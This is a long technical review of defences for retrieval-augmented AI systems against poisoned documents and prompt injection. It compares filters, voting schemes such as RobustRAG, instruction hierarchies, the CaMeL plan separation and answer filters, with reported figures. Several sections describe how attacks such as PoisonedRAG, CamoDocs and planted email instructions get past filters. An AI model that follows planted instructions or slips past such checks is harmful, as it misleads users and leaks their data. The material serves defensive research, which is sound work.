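One option is to look up each site's reputation score in a published dataset. The system in *From Questions to Trust Reports* (2026) does this and keeps the top three relevant documents that score at least 0.7. A site missing from the dataset gets 0.0, so the filter works as a list of approved sites and excludes a new local newspaper that hasn't been rated, just as it excludes the lowest-rated sites.

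A language model can also rate sources. A prompt in *AuthorityBench* (2026) has a model rate a batch of web addresses for authority from 0 to 9. This gives every site a score, but the prompt includes only the addresses. An address doesn't show that a domain changed hands last month, and an impostor can register one that sounds official.

### Classifiers that read each document

Filters that read a page's text should catch bad pages on good sites, but they can miss many harmful pages. Nawal and colleagues ran a safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, on 1,498 of the web pages they had graded by their stance towards a harmful request. The classifier, which saw each page without the request, passed three-quarters of them. It flagged only 39.4% of the pages that directly enabled the request, and 18.8% of those that opposed it.

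Some of the flagged pages were warnings, which an ordinary reader may need. Many of the pages that passed are harmful only in combination with a particular request. Even a perfect document filter would not prevent most of the rise in unsafe answers, according to the earlier calculation.

The error rates also depend on the setup. In a second test by the same team, on 577 pages from the two ends of the scale, the same classifier flagged 37.0% of opposing pages and 53.7% of enabling ones. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but it may come from how the researchers presented the pages to the classifier. A team should therefore measure the rates in its own system.

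Zhang and colleagues estimated how many extra model calls their agents would need if a language model screened each retrieved text for manipulation. Screening only user-generated pages would add 7–11%, and screening every page would add 33–61%. They didn't measure how well such screening would work. A small dedicated classifier would use less compute, but they know of no labelled collection of poisoned and genuine forum posts to train it on. The classifier could also discard honest advice that mentions a brand.

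### ShieldRAG: a retriever that scores safety

Yang, Zheng and colleagues, in *ShieldRAG*, build the check into the retriever. Labelled toxic text is scarce, so they had one model produce toxic versions of ordinary passages and trained another to recognise them. Over several rounds, the toxic versions became subtler and the recogniser improved. The retriever then learned to combine two scores:

S(q, d) = u(q, d) + λs(d)

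Here u is the document's relevance to the question, s is how safe its text looks, and λ sets the weight given to safety. The system discards documents that look too toxic and ranks the rest by S. During training, the team also penalised the retriever for ranking documents very differently from its original version, so that it would still find relevant text.

The team tested ShieldRAG against two existing attacks, one that disrupts answers in general and one that targets particular subjects. In the main experiments, planted documents made up 0.05% of the corpus. For Natural Questions, an ordinary retriever put at least one planted document in the top five for 87.1% of questions, while ShieldRAG did so for none. Under attack, the share of questions for which the right document was retrieved fell from 29.7% to 5.9%, and ShieldRAG restored it to 29.7%. Across five language models and seven datasets,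 no more than about 3% of answers with ShieldRAG were harmful or were refusals caused by planted text.

These are strong results against toxic text, such as abuse and hate speech. But ShieldRAG isn't designed to remove text that is false but not toxic, such as a sentence that dates the moon landing to July 1972. The defence it beat, TrustRAG, was designed to counter false facts, which makes the comparison less impressive. The paper reports no test against an attacker who rewrites toxic claims in polite language to get a better safety score.

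### What a 1% false-positive rate means

Suppose a company screens 1,000,000 pages, of which 100 are poisoned. Its classifier detects 90% of poisoned pages and wrongly flags 1% of good ones. (These figures are invented.)

poisoned pages caught = 0.90 × 100 = 90

good pages removed = 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999

Fewer than 1% of the removed pages are poisoned, and ten poisoned pages remain. Having staff review the flagged pages before removal would take about 336 hours, at two minutes per page.

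On a test set of 100 poisoned and 100 good pages, the same classifier would catch 90 of the poisoned pages and wrongly remove one good page. Many published tests use a mixture closer to this, so their results can look much better than those of a deployed filter.

If a filter screens only the documents that the retriever returns, poisoned pages may make up a much larger share of what it checks than of the whole corpus, at least for the questions that attackers target. But each false positive then removes a good document from the results for a user's question. With five good documents per question and a 1% false-positive rate, the filter removes at least one of them for 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%, of questions.

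Real false-positive rates can be far above 1%. Luo and colleagues built a checker for the AI search products they had tested. It attaches warnings to finished answers, but its web-address classifier could also run before a model reads the pages. The classifier uses 16 features of an address and its page, and the team trained it on 5,000 phishing and 5,000 legitimate addresses. A language model combines the classifier's results with a review of the answer's text.

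The researchers tested the checker on 70 high-risk answers. When a language model reviewed the text without the address classifier, 64 answers remained high-risk. With the full checker, 12 did. The full checker therefore succeeded on 83% of the answers, where success meant that the user got a warning.

The filter also wrongly flagged 368 of 1,069 addresses. The paper describes this 34.42% as a share of benign addresses, but the 1,069 include the malicious ones, so the true false-positive rate was higher. The exact rate can't be calculated from the table, partly because it lists more risky addresses for Grok than addresses in total. Without Grok, the rate is roughly 55%. Luo and colleagues consider the false alarms acceptable because a strict filter errs on the side of caution. But people may learn to ignore warnings from a tool that flags about half of all harmless links.

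### Why perplexity and paraphrasing failed against PoisonedRAG

Some attacks leave traces in the text, such as strings of odd words that fool an embedding model. Perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model, can reveal them. For a text of N tokens it is

PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(xₙ | earlier tokens))

where p is the probability that the model gave to each token before seeing it. If every token had a probability of one in 20, the perplexity is 20. Gibberish scores much higher.

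Both parts of PoisonedRAG's planted texts, the copied question and the false passage after it, read naturally. In *TriShieldRAG*, Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026) report the original test results as area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned text looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. Perplexity scored 0.25 on Natural Questions and 0.12 on MS MARCO, which means the poisoned texts usually looked more natural than the clean ones.

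Zhang and colleagues found the same with forum posts. They compared 300 snippets containing planted recommendations with 300 genuine ones, and the planted snippets were on average more fluent by all three measures they used. A filter could flag unusually fluent text instead, but its AUC would be only 0.62 to 0.68. It would also flag genuine posts that are well written, and an attacker could get past it by adding a few typos.

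Paraphrasing the question before the search is meant to stop it from matching a planted text that copies the original wording. This defense does little, as the earlier test with reworded questions showed, because rewording barely changes the embedding. PoisonedRAG still succeeded 79–93% of the time across all three datasets.

Mohanty and colleagues report that removing duplicates had no effect. The filter looked for identical texts, but a language model had written each planted text separately.

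### FilterRAG: counting words that match the question

PoisonedRAG does leave one trace. Its texts are short and full of words from the question and the false answer. Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues, in *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, use this in a filter called FilterRAG. For each retrieved text d, a small language model first answers the question from that text alone. The filter then calculates

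density = (number of times that matching words appear in d) / (number of different words in d)

A word matches if its meaning is close enough to that of a word in the question or the small model's answer. Suppose a planted text has 40 different words and matching words appear 14 times. Its density is 0.35, above the default threshold of 0.2, so FilterRAG drops it. An encyclopedia passage with 70 different words and nine matches has a density of 0.13 and stays. (Both texts are invented.)

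The choice of threshold matters a great deal, as the results for GPT-4 on MS MARCO show.

| Threshold | Poisoned share of the texts kept | Attack success rate | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5% | 5% | 62.4% |
| 0.2 | 6.5% | 9% | 84.0% |
| 0.3 | 23.0% | 20% | 76.4% |
| 0.4 | 54.0% | 32% | 46.2% |
| 0.5 | 76.5% | 54% | 28.0% |

At a threshold of 0.1, the filter discards too many genuine texts, and above 0.2 it lets in too many planted ones. A second version, ML-FilterRAG, avoids the need to choose a threshold by training a classifier on the density and three other features, including perplexity. On Natural Questions with GPT-3.5, the attack succeeded 88% of the time without a defence, 3% with FilterRAG and 2% with ML-FilterRAG. Accuracy was 75.6% with FilterRAG and 81.1% with ML-FilterRAG, compared with 83.1% without an attack.

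The paper's conclusion gives the gap from an unattacked system as at most 0.2%. But the largest drop in the paper's tables with the default settings is about 19 percentage points, so the authors may have meant 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. A badly chosen threshold makes the drop much larger.

The test also favored the filter. Each question came with four candidate texts, two planted and two genuine, and the system needed two, so a perfect filter would always leave exactly enough genuine text. A real system can't count on that. Edemacu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the filter only against PoisonedRAG, the attack whose patterns it screens for, and not against other kinds of poisoning.

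### When the attacker knows the filter

*CamoDocs* (Jung, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested an even simpler check, which drops any retrieved text that repeats nearly the whole question in order. Genuine documents rarely do this, so the check reduced accuracy only slightly. It kept the success rates of three older attacks, including PoisonedRAG and CorruptRAG, below 12% in every test.

The team then designed an attack, also called CamoDocs, that doesn't copy the question. It combines a false passage with ordinary text on the same topic and varies the wording so that the planted documents don't resemble one another. With ten planted documents per question, its average success rate across the defences was 61.8% against GPT-5.4-mini and 55.1% against Claude Haiku 4.5. Padding a false claim with ordinary text would probably also lower its density in FilterRAG, which the study didn't test.

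TrustRAG resisted CamoDocs best. It removes groups of retrieved texts with suspiciously similar embeddings, as well as texts that conflict with what the model already knows. But it also removes many legitimate documents. In a test with no attack, on questions about fictional events where the model had to rely on the documents, TrustRAG discarded 91.5% of the documents and accuracy fell from 29.1% to 5.8%. A company's internal policies are like those fictional events, because the model never learned them in training.

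Mohanty and colleagues reported a similar failure of their own three-layer defence. The first layer screens documents as they enter the corpus, and the others work on the retrieved documents and the answer. Against the published PoisonedRAG texts, the defence cut the attack success rate from 79% to 1%. The researchers then removed the copied question from each document and added a plausible title, but kept the false claims. All 500 documents passed the first layer with a suspicion score of zero. The modified attack succeeded 62% of the time against the defence, slightly more often than the 56% it achieved with no defence.

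Some filters do not fail this way. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) describes RAGuard, which combines three filters, and reports that it remained highly effective after GPT-4 or human annotators had rewritten the poisoned texts. The results may differ because a general rewrite can leave in place the feature a filter looks for, whereas Mohanty and colleagues removed exactly what their first layer looked for. *RAGSentinel* (2026) argues that any defence based only on the surface of a text relies on material the attacker controls. A filter's result against an attacker who doesn't know about it is therefore best read as an upper limit on its protection.

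Zhang and colleagues also had no success looking for oddities in the output. Reports that named the invented product were very similar to clean reports on the same questions, since one extra recommendation changes little. Their baseline was weak, because it compared clean reports on differently worded questions, which would differ more anyway. In any case, a live system couldn't run this check, because it has no clean copy of its report to compare with.

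### Judging the request and the document together

Since harm often depends on the combination of request and page, a classifier could read both. Nawal and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3 this way on the same 577 pairs of harmful requests and relevant pages. They then replaced every request with a neutral instruction to summarise the page, and added 488 harmless trivia questions with their source pages. The table shows how often the classifier flagged the input as harmful.

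| | Request alone | Page alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 97.1% | 45.6% | 86.1% |
| Neutral request, same pages | 0.0% | 45.6% | 35.0% |
| Harmless trivia | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The classifier caught 86.1% of harmful pairs of requests and pages, with no false alarms on trivia. It caught 97.1% from the request alone, so adding the page made detection worse. A mild page seems to make the classifier less likely to flag a harmful request. Of the pairs where it flagged the request but not the page, it let more than a fifth through.

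With a neutral request, the rate fell to 35.0%. That may be too low or too high, depending on the user. Someone planning a crime can ask for a summary and get the same details. A fire warden has a legitimate reason to ask for a summary of an evacuation guide, yet the classifier flagged 27.4% of neutral requests about pages that opposed the harmful act. The perfect score on trivia is weak evidence about such cases, because trivia questions are rarely alarming.

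A team can get most of the benefit by checking the request before the system searches. This takes less compute and keeps the agent from fetching harmful material. The joint check can then run on the search results, mainly for requests that look harmless.

### Why bad documents are hard to recognise

A false statement and a true one may differ only in a date, so a style detector can't tell them apart. A filter can compare the date with other sources, but then it needs a way to determine which of them are reliable. If it compares the date with the model's built-in knowledge, it will also reject genuine news and corrections.

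Filtering dangerous material poses a different problem, because the same accurate, well-sourced page can serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. A toxicologist and a poisoner may need the same paragraph about lethal doses. The document doesn't show who is reading it, and the request often includes little about the reader's purpose.

Pages can also change after a filter has approved them, much as the Reddit thread about cholesterol later gained a link to an app. A team can store a fingerprint of each approved page and rescreen the page when the fingerprint changes. On a busy forum, every comment changes the fingerprint, so rescreening brings back much of the work of screening pages when a user asks a question.

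Relevance causes the most trouble for filtering because the purpose of retrieval is to find relevant documents. Nawal and colleagues tried to keep the useful part of a page while removing its harmful effect. On six models, reading the full page raised the harmfulness score by 0.92 points compared with no page. Replacing each page with a 400-word factual summary still left a rise of 0.58, and passing on only the five most relevant passages left a rise of 0.88. A good summary keeps the topic, which is what weakened the refusals. Planted falsehoods also depend on relevance.

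### Where a strict list makes sense

A strict approved list works best in a narrow field with a few accountable publishers. A hospital assistant that answers questions about drug doses could use the national formulary, the hospital's own protocols and the manufacturers' current leaflets. Staff can read everything on the list and notice any changes. If the list has no answer, the assistant can refer the question to a pharmacist, which takes a few minutes but reduces the risk of a fatal dosing error.

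The same list would serve patients badly if they asked what it is like to live with a drug's side effects, because official sources may contain little about that and the best accounts may be in forums. The same goes for local restaurants, faults in new products and events that happened this morning, and blocking the worst sites doesn't fill these gaps.

Open questions also raise the problem of who decides which sources are reliable. Whoever sets the scores may have an interest in the answers. If a manufacturer approves only its own website, its chatbot will never retrieve an independent safety test. On a disputed political subject, a list of official sources gives governments a large say in the answer, and a list of established newspapers can leave out people who dispute those newspapers' account. Small publishers and those writing in less common languages are the most likely to be missing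 from such lists, and a rule like the 0.0 default excludes any source that isn't listed.

Some sites do have long records of fraud or fabrication, so these problems don't make lists arbitrary. But a team that uses a list should be able to say who compiled it, by what criteria, and how a site can appeal. It should also log the questions for which the list removed every relevant document, because users can't see what the filter removed.

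One product can also use different rules for different questions. A travel assistant might take an airline's phone number only from the airline's own site and still read forums for advice on the best seats.

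## Limiting what any one document can do to the answer

An attacker who knows a system's filters can often get a document past them, so developers also need to limit the damage when the model reads it. They can reduce each document's influence on the answer, label retrieved text as untrusted, restrict what the model can do, and check the answer before the user sees it.

### Answering from each passage separately

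When the model reads all the passages in one context, a planted passage can affect how it reads the others, for example with a statement that they are outdated. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes RobustRAG, a system that prevents this by having the model answer from each passage separately and then combining the answers. A planted passage can then corrupt only the answer drawn from it.

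Suppose the system retrieves ten passages for a multiple-choice question. Seven lead the model to answer A, one leads it to answer B, and two don't contain an answer. An attacker who wants B does best by replacing passages that support A, because each replacement takes a vote from A and gives one to B.

| Passages replaced | Votes for A | Votes for B | No answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 1 | 2 | A wins |
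| 1 | 6 | 2 | 2 | A wins |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 2 | A wins |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 | Tie |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 2 | B wins |

A is certain to win if

votes for A − votes for B > 2 × passages replaced

A leads by 6 votes here, so its lead can survive two replacements but not three. The wording of the planted passages doesn't matter, because each passage gets only one vote, however persuasive it is. An attack success rate, by contrast, covers only the attacks somebody has tried.

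Written answers are harder to count, since "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are the same answer in different words. One version of RobustRAG therefore extracts keywords from each answer and counts each keyword at most once per answer. It keeps the keywords whose count reaches a threshold, and the model writes the final answer from those alone, without seeing the passages again. The threshold is

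μ = min(αn, β)

where n is the number of passages that produced an answer. For short answers, the researchers set α to 0.2 and β to 3. With ten answers the threshold is 2, so a false keyword from one planted passage is dropped unless another answer also contains it.

A second version builds the answer one token at a time. It adds up the probabilities the model gives each possible next token after reading each passage separately, and picks the token with the highest total. For long answers, if the top token's lead over the second is too small, it uses the token the model would have written without any documents.

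With one planted passage among ten, RobustRAG guaranteed a correct answer to 69–71% of multiple-choice questions and 26–38% of questions with short written answers. These are lower limits, so accuracy under an actual attack can be higher. On one set of short-answer questions, Mistral 7B was guaranteed to answer only 38% correctly but answered 72% correctly under two actual attacks, about the same as with no attack. Attack success rates reached 100% in some tests without RobustRAG and never exceeded 15% with it.

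RobustRAG took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as ordinary RAG and lost detail in longer answers. Even with no attack, the keyword version lowered the average quality score of short biographies written by Mistral from 78.4 to 64.8 out of 100.

Voting is also poorly suited to questions like HotpotQA's, because no single passage leads to the answer. *Prevented is Not Protected* tested an adapted keyword version on that dataset. With one planted passage, the defence removed the false answer from 15 of 100 responses but introduced it into 15 others, counting responses that mentioned the false answer only to reject it. The defence did better on Natural Questions, where the share of responses endorsing the false answer, as classified by a judge model, fell from 42% to 20%.

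If an attacker might plant instructions in a retrieved document, the separate model calls also need to run without tools. Otherwise the model could follow a planted instruction and send an email before the system counts any votes.

### When the majority is wrong

RobustRAG's guarantee disappears when half of the ten passages are planted, because the honest ones can no longer outnumber them. PoisonedRAG filled nearly all the places in the context, so it would win most votes. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, the keyword defence endorsed the false answer to 71% of HotpotQA questions and 57% of Natural Questions when the attacker had planted five passages and the system retrieved five. (These figures leave out questions on which the judge was unsure.)

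A single planted document can also succeed more often than the guarantee might suggest. When Zhao and colleagues tested their "official revision" attack against a defence modelled on RobustRAG, it succeeded 43% of the time on Natural Questions, 39% on HotpotQA and 20% on MS MARCO, about half its rates without the defence. One possible reason is that they retrieved only five passages. With RobustRAG's original settings, a keyword would then need to appear in only 0.2 × 5 = 1 answer to be kept, so a keyword from one planted passage would survive. The other passages may also have lacked the correct answer.

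The vote can produce a wrong answer without any attacker. If seven of ten honest pages repeat an outdated figure, RobustRAG will return that figure rather than the correction on the other three. Its guarantee limits how far planted passages can change the result, but the result may be false even without them. The votes may also not be independent, since ten websites that copy one press release get ten votes. In a data void, such as the hot-dog ranking, a single page determines the answer.

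Asking several models doesn't solve this if they all read the same passages. Mohanty and colleagues had models from three companies vote on the answer. In one test, the attack succeeded almost 99% of the time, and the models' agreement reached 0.96 on a scale where 1 is unanimous. The researchers concluded that separating the passages matters more than using models from different companies.

### Weighing sources and comparing them with built-in knowledge

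Later systems try to keep the protection of a vote without losing so much detail. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) also starts with a separate answer from each document. A second model then checks every pair of answers for contradictions, and the system finds the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict one another. If two sets are the same size, it picks the one with higher-ranked documents. The language model then reads the chosen documents together and writes the answer, so it can combine their details.

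Astute RAG instead compares the documents with the model's built-in knowledge. According to *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025), the model writes passages from memory. It then labels each passage as remembered or retrieved, groups those that agree, removes any that seem unreliable, and writes an answer from each group. *Astute RAG* (2024) presents this as a way to cope with poor search results and conflicting information, not primarily as a defence against attackers.

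Shen and colleagues compared these systems by placing an instruction in one of ten passages. The table shows how often GPT-4o-mini correctly answered questions from the Natural Questions dataset.

| System | No attack | Planted passage ranked first | Planted passage ranked last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 66.6% | 31.2% | 41.0% |
| Astute RAG | 59.0% | 58.0% | 55.4% |
| RobustRAG | 60.4% | 57.6% | 59.4% |
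| ReliabilityRAG | 66.0% | 59.6% | 65.4% |

ReliabilityRAG lost almost no accuracy when there was no attack. It also scored 80.1 out of 100 on biographies, compared with 61.2 for RobustRAG. Astute RAG's protection depended heavily on the model. With Llama 3.2 3B, its accuracy fell from 62.2% to 9.0% when the planted passage came first, perhaps because the model read that passage while comparing the sources and followed it.

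ReliabilityRAG also has a guarantee, but with more conditions. If no more than a fifth of the documents are planted and the model that detects contradictions rarely makes mistakes, the chance of a planted document getting through approaches zero as the number of documents grows. The detector used in the tests was about 91% accurate on ordinary text but only 70% on deliberately difficult examples.

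The system also treats a high rank as a sign of reliability. This is reasonable for a search engine whose owner has fought spam for decades. It is much less reasonable for a company index that ranks passages by similarity, because a planted text can rank first by copying the question. A planted text may also be consistent with the others, as when one page recommends an invented restaurant and nine recommend real ones.

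Other defences look for patterns across the whole set of passages. *RAGSentinel* compares the model's internal representations of the passages to find a consensus, and reports attack success rates of at most 11% in most of its tests. Jiao and colleagues' GuardRAG does nearly the opposite, removing clusters of passages that look coordinated. They acknowledge that it may miss an attack with only a few planted documents and may remove legitimate documents that agree closely.

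### Telling the model which text to distrust

A developer can mark retrieved text to show the model where it begins and ends. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024) describes two ways to do this. The simpler one puts special markers before and after the document. The other, called datamarking, replaces every space in the document with an unusual character, and the system's instructions tell the model not to follow instructions in text marked this way. Since the mark appears throughout the document, an attacker can't escape it by adding a fake closing marker.

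Google tried a similar method on Gemini, inserting a marker after every eight characters of an email's sender, subject and body. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) estimates that this roughly doubles the number of tokens in the marked text, which is usually a small part of the context.

Marking the boundary between instructions and data works only if the model treats the two differently. StruQ marks this boundary with special tokens, but *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) notes that a model without the matching training may ignore the separation.

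Developers of models therefore also train them to rank instructions by origin, an approach called the instruction hierarchy. In OpenAI's version, system messages come first, followed by messages from the application's developer, messages from the user, and the results of tools such as web search. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, write the rule as

B_i = B_{i−1} ∩ C_i if the two overlap, and B_i = B_{i−1} otherwise

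When instructions are ranked, the model follows a lower-ranked one if some response can satisfy both it and the higher-ranked ones, and ignores it otherwise. For example, when a developer forbids sharing customer records and a web page asks for them, the model should ignore the page's request. The rule helps less when a page asks the model to mention one brand first, because that may not conflict with anything the user or developer wrote.

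Guo and colleagues used reinforcement learning to teach GPT-5 Mini this ranking. During training, an attacker model wrote lower-ranked instructions meant to make GPT-5 Mini break a higher-ranked one, and a short program checked whether it had. The researchers then paid people to attack the model and let them keep revising their attempts. These attacks succeeded on 36.2% of tasks before training and 11.7% afterwards. Adding a monitor that checked each response for violations reduced the rate to 7.1%.

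The tasks involved things like keeping a PIN secret, not answering questions about retrieved documents. In tests of prompt injection, the trained model resisted every attack in OpenAI's own collection, up from 44%, but on a public benchmark it improved only from 88% to 91%. The training made the model slightly worse in ordinary use. Its answers beat those of o1, an older OpenAI model, 66% of the time, down from 71%, and a measure of user preference fell from 0.46 to 0.40. Its scores on science and mathematics tests hardly changed.

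Giving untrusted text a lower rank can also make attacks more likely to succeed. Gros and Gleave (2026), in *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs*, expected attacks to be harder when the untrusted text was in a tool result, the position with the least authority. They tested seven models on three grading tasks, in which the attacker wanted a good grade for a bad answer. Attacks succeeded clearly more often with the tool result in 29 of 60 comparisons, and clearly less often in one. When GPT-5.4 graded mathematics with a warning not to trust the answer, attacks succeeded 2% of the time if the answer was in the user's message and 63% if it was in a tool result.

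The researchers suspect that models learn during training to treat tool results as a source of truth. Grading differs from RAG, but many RAG systems deliver retrieved passages as tool results, so developers should test both positions before choosing one.

Warnings about false information can backfire too. *Prevented is Not Protected* prompted Llama 3 8B to be cautious about unreliable evidence. With one planted passage, the share of responses that endorsed the false answer rose from 35% to 61% on HotpotQA and from 42% to 55% on Natural Questions. Listing trusted websites in the prompt has a limited effect. In a test with questions about Iceland, *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) found that such a list doubled the share of citations from the listed sites, but about four in five citations still came from elsewhere.

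A model that ranked instructions perfectly could still repeat a retrieved document's claim that the first moon landing was in July 1972, because a false date isn't an instruction.

### Limiting what the model can do

Some designs protect a system even when the model that reads a document follows instructions in it. CaMeL, a design from 2025, separates the part that plans actions from the part that reads documents. Suppose an employee asks an assistant to find the date of a supplier meeting in their email and add it to their calendar. The planner receives only this request and plans to search the email, extract the date, and create the event. A second model reads the email but can't use tools or change the plan. If the email also contains an instruction to forward the employee's inbox to a stranger, the inbox isn't forwarded, because the plan has no forwarding step.

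The same attacker can still put the wrong date in the email, and the assistant will add it to the calendar. The design also makes some useful requests difficult. If the employee asks the assistant to do whatever is on the to-do list in an email, the planner can't choose the steps without knowing what the list contains.

Mohanty and colleagues describe a related design for answering questions, Cordon-MAS. One model turns the retrieved documents into a structured list of claims, and another checks the claims against one another. The model that writes the answer receives only the claims that pass, so persuasive wording in the original documents never reaches it. Each question takes three or four model calls in sequence, which makes the system slower. A false claim could still pass if no other source contradicts it.

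Most systems can get some of this protection more simply by giving the model fewer permissions. A chatbot that answers questions about the staff handbook, for example, can lose the ability to send email without becoming less useful. Restricting outside images and links has a small drawback, since answers lose pictures and some useful links. To stop an attack like EchoLeak, these restrictions need to cover every way of writing a link and every approved site that can pass data on.

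Google uses several such limits in Gemini for Workspace, its office software. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, lists user confirmation, the cleaning of web addresses and rules about which tools can follow one another. A rule about tool order could, for example, stop an assistant from sending a message after it has read an email from outside the company. When a new attack appears, Google can change these rules through settings, which is faster than retraining a model. Gavish doesn't report how many attacks the rules stop or how often they interrupt harmless work.

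Asking the user to confirm works best for actions that are hard to undo, such as payments, deletions and messages to new contacts. The request should show the exact recipient and contents, because "Send the summary?" looks the same whether the summary is going to a colleague or an attacker. If the assistant asks too often, people will probably start approving requests without reading them. It also can't finish a job overnight if someone has to approve each step.

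### Checking the finished answer

Permissions don't stop a model from writing something harmful, but a safety classifier can check the answer before the user sees it. Nawal and colleagues tested this by running Llama Guard 3 on the answers from their study of web pages and replacing every flagged answer with a refusal.

| What the model read | Harmful answers, no filter | Harmful answers, with filter | False-positive rate |
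|---|---|---|---|
| No page | 24.6% | 3.6% | 7–9% |
| A page pasted into the prompt | 37.9% | 5.0% | 14–18% |
| A page fetched for the harmful request | 46.4% | 5.1% | 21–25% |
| A page fetched beforehand (DEFER) | 38.1% | 4.3% | 15–19% |

The filter removed about 89% of the harm when the model fetched a page for the request and 85% when it didn't. The rate of harmful answers was still higher with retrieval because the model had written many more of them before filtering.

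The false-positive rate roughly tripled when the model fetched a page for the request. However, every request in this test was harmful, so the 21–25% rate doesn't measure how many ordinary answers users would lose. A team would need to measure that on its own users' legitimate questions. Some of the wrongly flagged answers may also have been borderline, because the judge counted an answer as harmful only if it scored at least 3 out of 5.

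A safety classifier will usually pass a calmly worded false statement, and it may not recognise a scammer's phone number. Its check also comes too late if the model has already sent an email or saved a memory. If a system displays an answer as the model writes it, users may read the harmful part before the classifier has seen the whole text. Waiting for the check avoids this but delays the answer.

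### Whether citations help users catch errors

Citations are meant to let users do some of the checking, but few do. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) reports a user study in which people using ChatGPT hovered over about 22% of references and clicked about 12%. Rates were lower on the other platforms. Most users were satisfied with the answers, even on systems with less accurate references. People interviewed for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) said they valued sources but that checking them took considerable effort. Several took the presence of sources as evidence that the system had actively looked for information.

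More citations can make an answer more convincing without making it more accurate. *Search Arena* (2025) found that users preferred answers with more citations. Li and Aral (2025) found that even incorrect citations can increase trust, according to *Scoring With the Engine* (2026), whose author runs a company that sells software for improving visibility in AI search.

*Verified Misguidance* (2026) reports that 30.6% of the citations it examined distorted their sources and 27.1% pointed to sources unsuitable for the subject. The choice of search provider affected citation quality more than the choice of language model did.

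A user who opens a cited source can catch an answer that distorts it, but a planted page will usually support the false answer. The Reddit thread behind the invented restaurant did recommend it, and in EchoLeak the planted email prevented its own citation. Labels showing that anyone can edit a page or that a post is eleven years old might help more than a bare link, because users could see a reason for doubt without opening the page. Citations more reliably help the system's owner, who can use them to find the page behind a bad answer.

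### Matching the measures to the four failures

| Measure | False documents | Documents with instructions | Documents that weaken refusals | Dangerous or fraudulent material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate answers and a vote | Helps if most passages are honest and correct | Helps on the same terms, if the separate calls have no tools | Unlikely to help, since one relevant passage can be enough | Helps if good pages outnumber bad ones |
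| Weighing sources by rank | Helps if attackers can't reach the top ranks | Helps on the same terms | Unlikely to help | Helps if the search engine ranks bad pages low |
| Comparing with built-in knowledge | Helps with familiar facts, but can reject real news | Unreliable with some models | Unlikely to help | Little help with new scams or phone numbers |
| Marking text and ranking instructions | No protection | Often lowers the success rate, but can backfire | Might help, but needs testing with documents | No protection |
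| Separating planning from reading | No protection | Blocks unplanned actions, but not slanted answers | No protection | No protection |
| Few permissions, restricted links, confirmation | No protection | Limits the damage | No protection | Can block some bad links |
| Filter on the answer | Misses most false statements | Catches some effects, but not earlier actions | Removes most harmful answers and some harmless ones | Needs separate checks on links and contact details |
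| Citations | Help if the user checks other sources too | Fail if the instruction hides the source | No protection | Help if the user recognises a bad source |

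## Measuring the whole system and responding when a bad document gets through

Testing safeguards separately can make a system look safer than it is, because several safeguards may miss the same documents. Suppose a document filter lets through 10% of planted texts, and an answer filter misses 10% of the bad answers that result. If the two filters make unrelated mistakes, only 1% of attacks get past both. But if both look for toxic wording, a false statement in neutral language that passes the first will probably pass the second, and close to 10% of attacks could get past both. To find out, a team has to send planted texts through the complete system.

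### Testing the system that users will get

A model's published safety score covers only the model, but the complete system also includes the retriever, the corpus, the instructions and any filters and tools. In An and colleagues' tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3-8B were equally safe without documents, but Llama gave unsafe answers about nine times as often as Claude once the researchers added them.

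Models' safety rankings without documents carry over to use with documents better than their scores do. An and colleagues concluded that the safest model without documents will probably be the safest with them. Indira Saravanan and Fraser's results partly support this. Phi-4 was the safest of their five models both with and without documents, but Qwen was third without documents and last when the documents contained the answer or covered the same topic. A team can shortlist models by their scores without documents, then test each one with the team's own retriever and corpus.

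Attacks prepared without documents don't reliably work once the system adds them, either. An and colleagues tested this using two programs that search for text to add to a harmful question so that a model will answer it. For each of two models, they chose 50 questions that the model refused both with and without documents, and ran each program five times per question. Most of the prompts prepared for Llama-3-8B without documents failed once the system added any, although prompts with readable added text worked slightly more often than those with gibberish. More of the prompts still worked on Mistral, the less safe model.

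Prompts prepared with five documents already in the context also lost much of their effect, because the retriever reads the added text too. If q is the question, a is the added text and R is the retriever, the attacker prepared the prompt for

G(i ⊕ R(q) ⊕ qa)

but the system computes

G(i ⊕ R(qa) ⊕ qa)

The retriever in this study, BM25, ranks documents by the words they share with the query, so extra words can change the ranking.

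Standard jailbreak tests are a poor guide to how a RAG system would handle prompts designed for that system. A prompt that fails today might also work after a corpus update changes which documents the system retrieves.

### What to report

A single attack success rate can hide important differences, as in this invented comparison of two versions of a chatbot.

| Measure | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
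| Planted text reaches the model | 60% | 20% |
| Attack succeeds if the text reaches the model | 10% | 30% |
| Attack succeeds overall | 6% | 6% |
| Harmless questions answered correctly | 85% | 70% |
| Harmless questions refused | 2% | 12% |

The overall rates are equal, but Version B depends on its retriever missing the planted text. If an attacker worded the text well enough to raise B's exposure rate to 60%, the attack would succeed 18% of the time. Version B is also less useful to ordinary users.

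The last two rows matter because a system that answers badly can look safe, as Gemma 7B did in An and colleagues' tests. When given documents, it correctly answered only 42.5% of harmless questions, compared with 64–78% for the other models.

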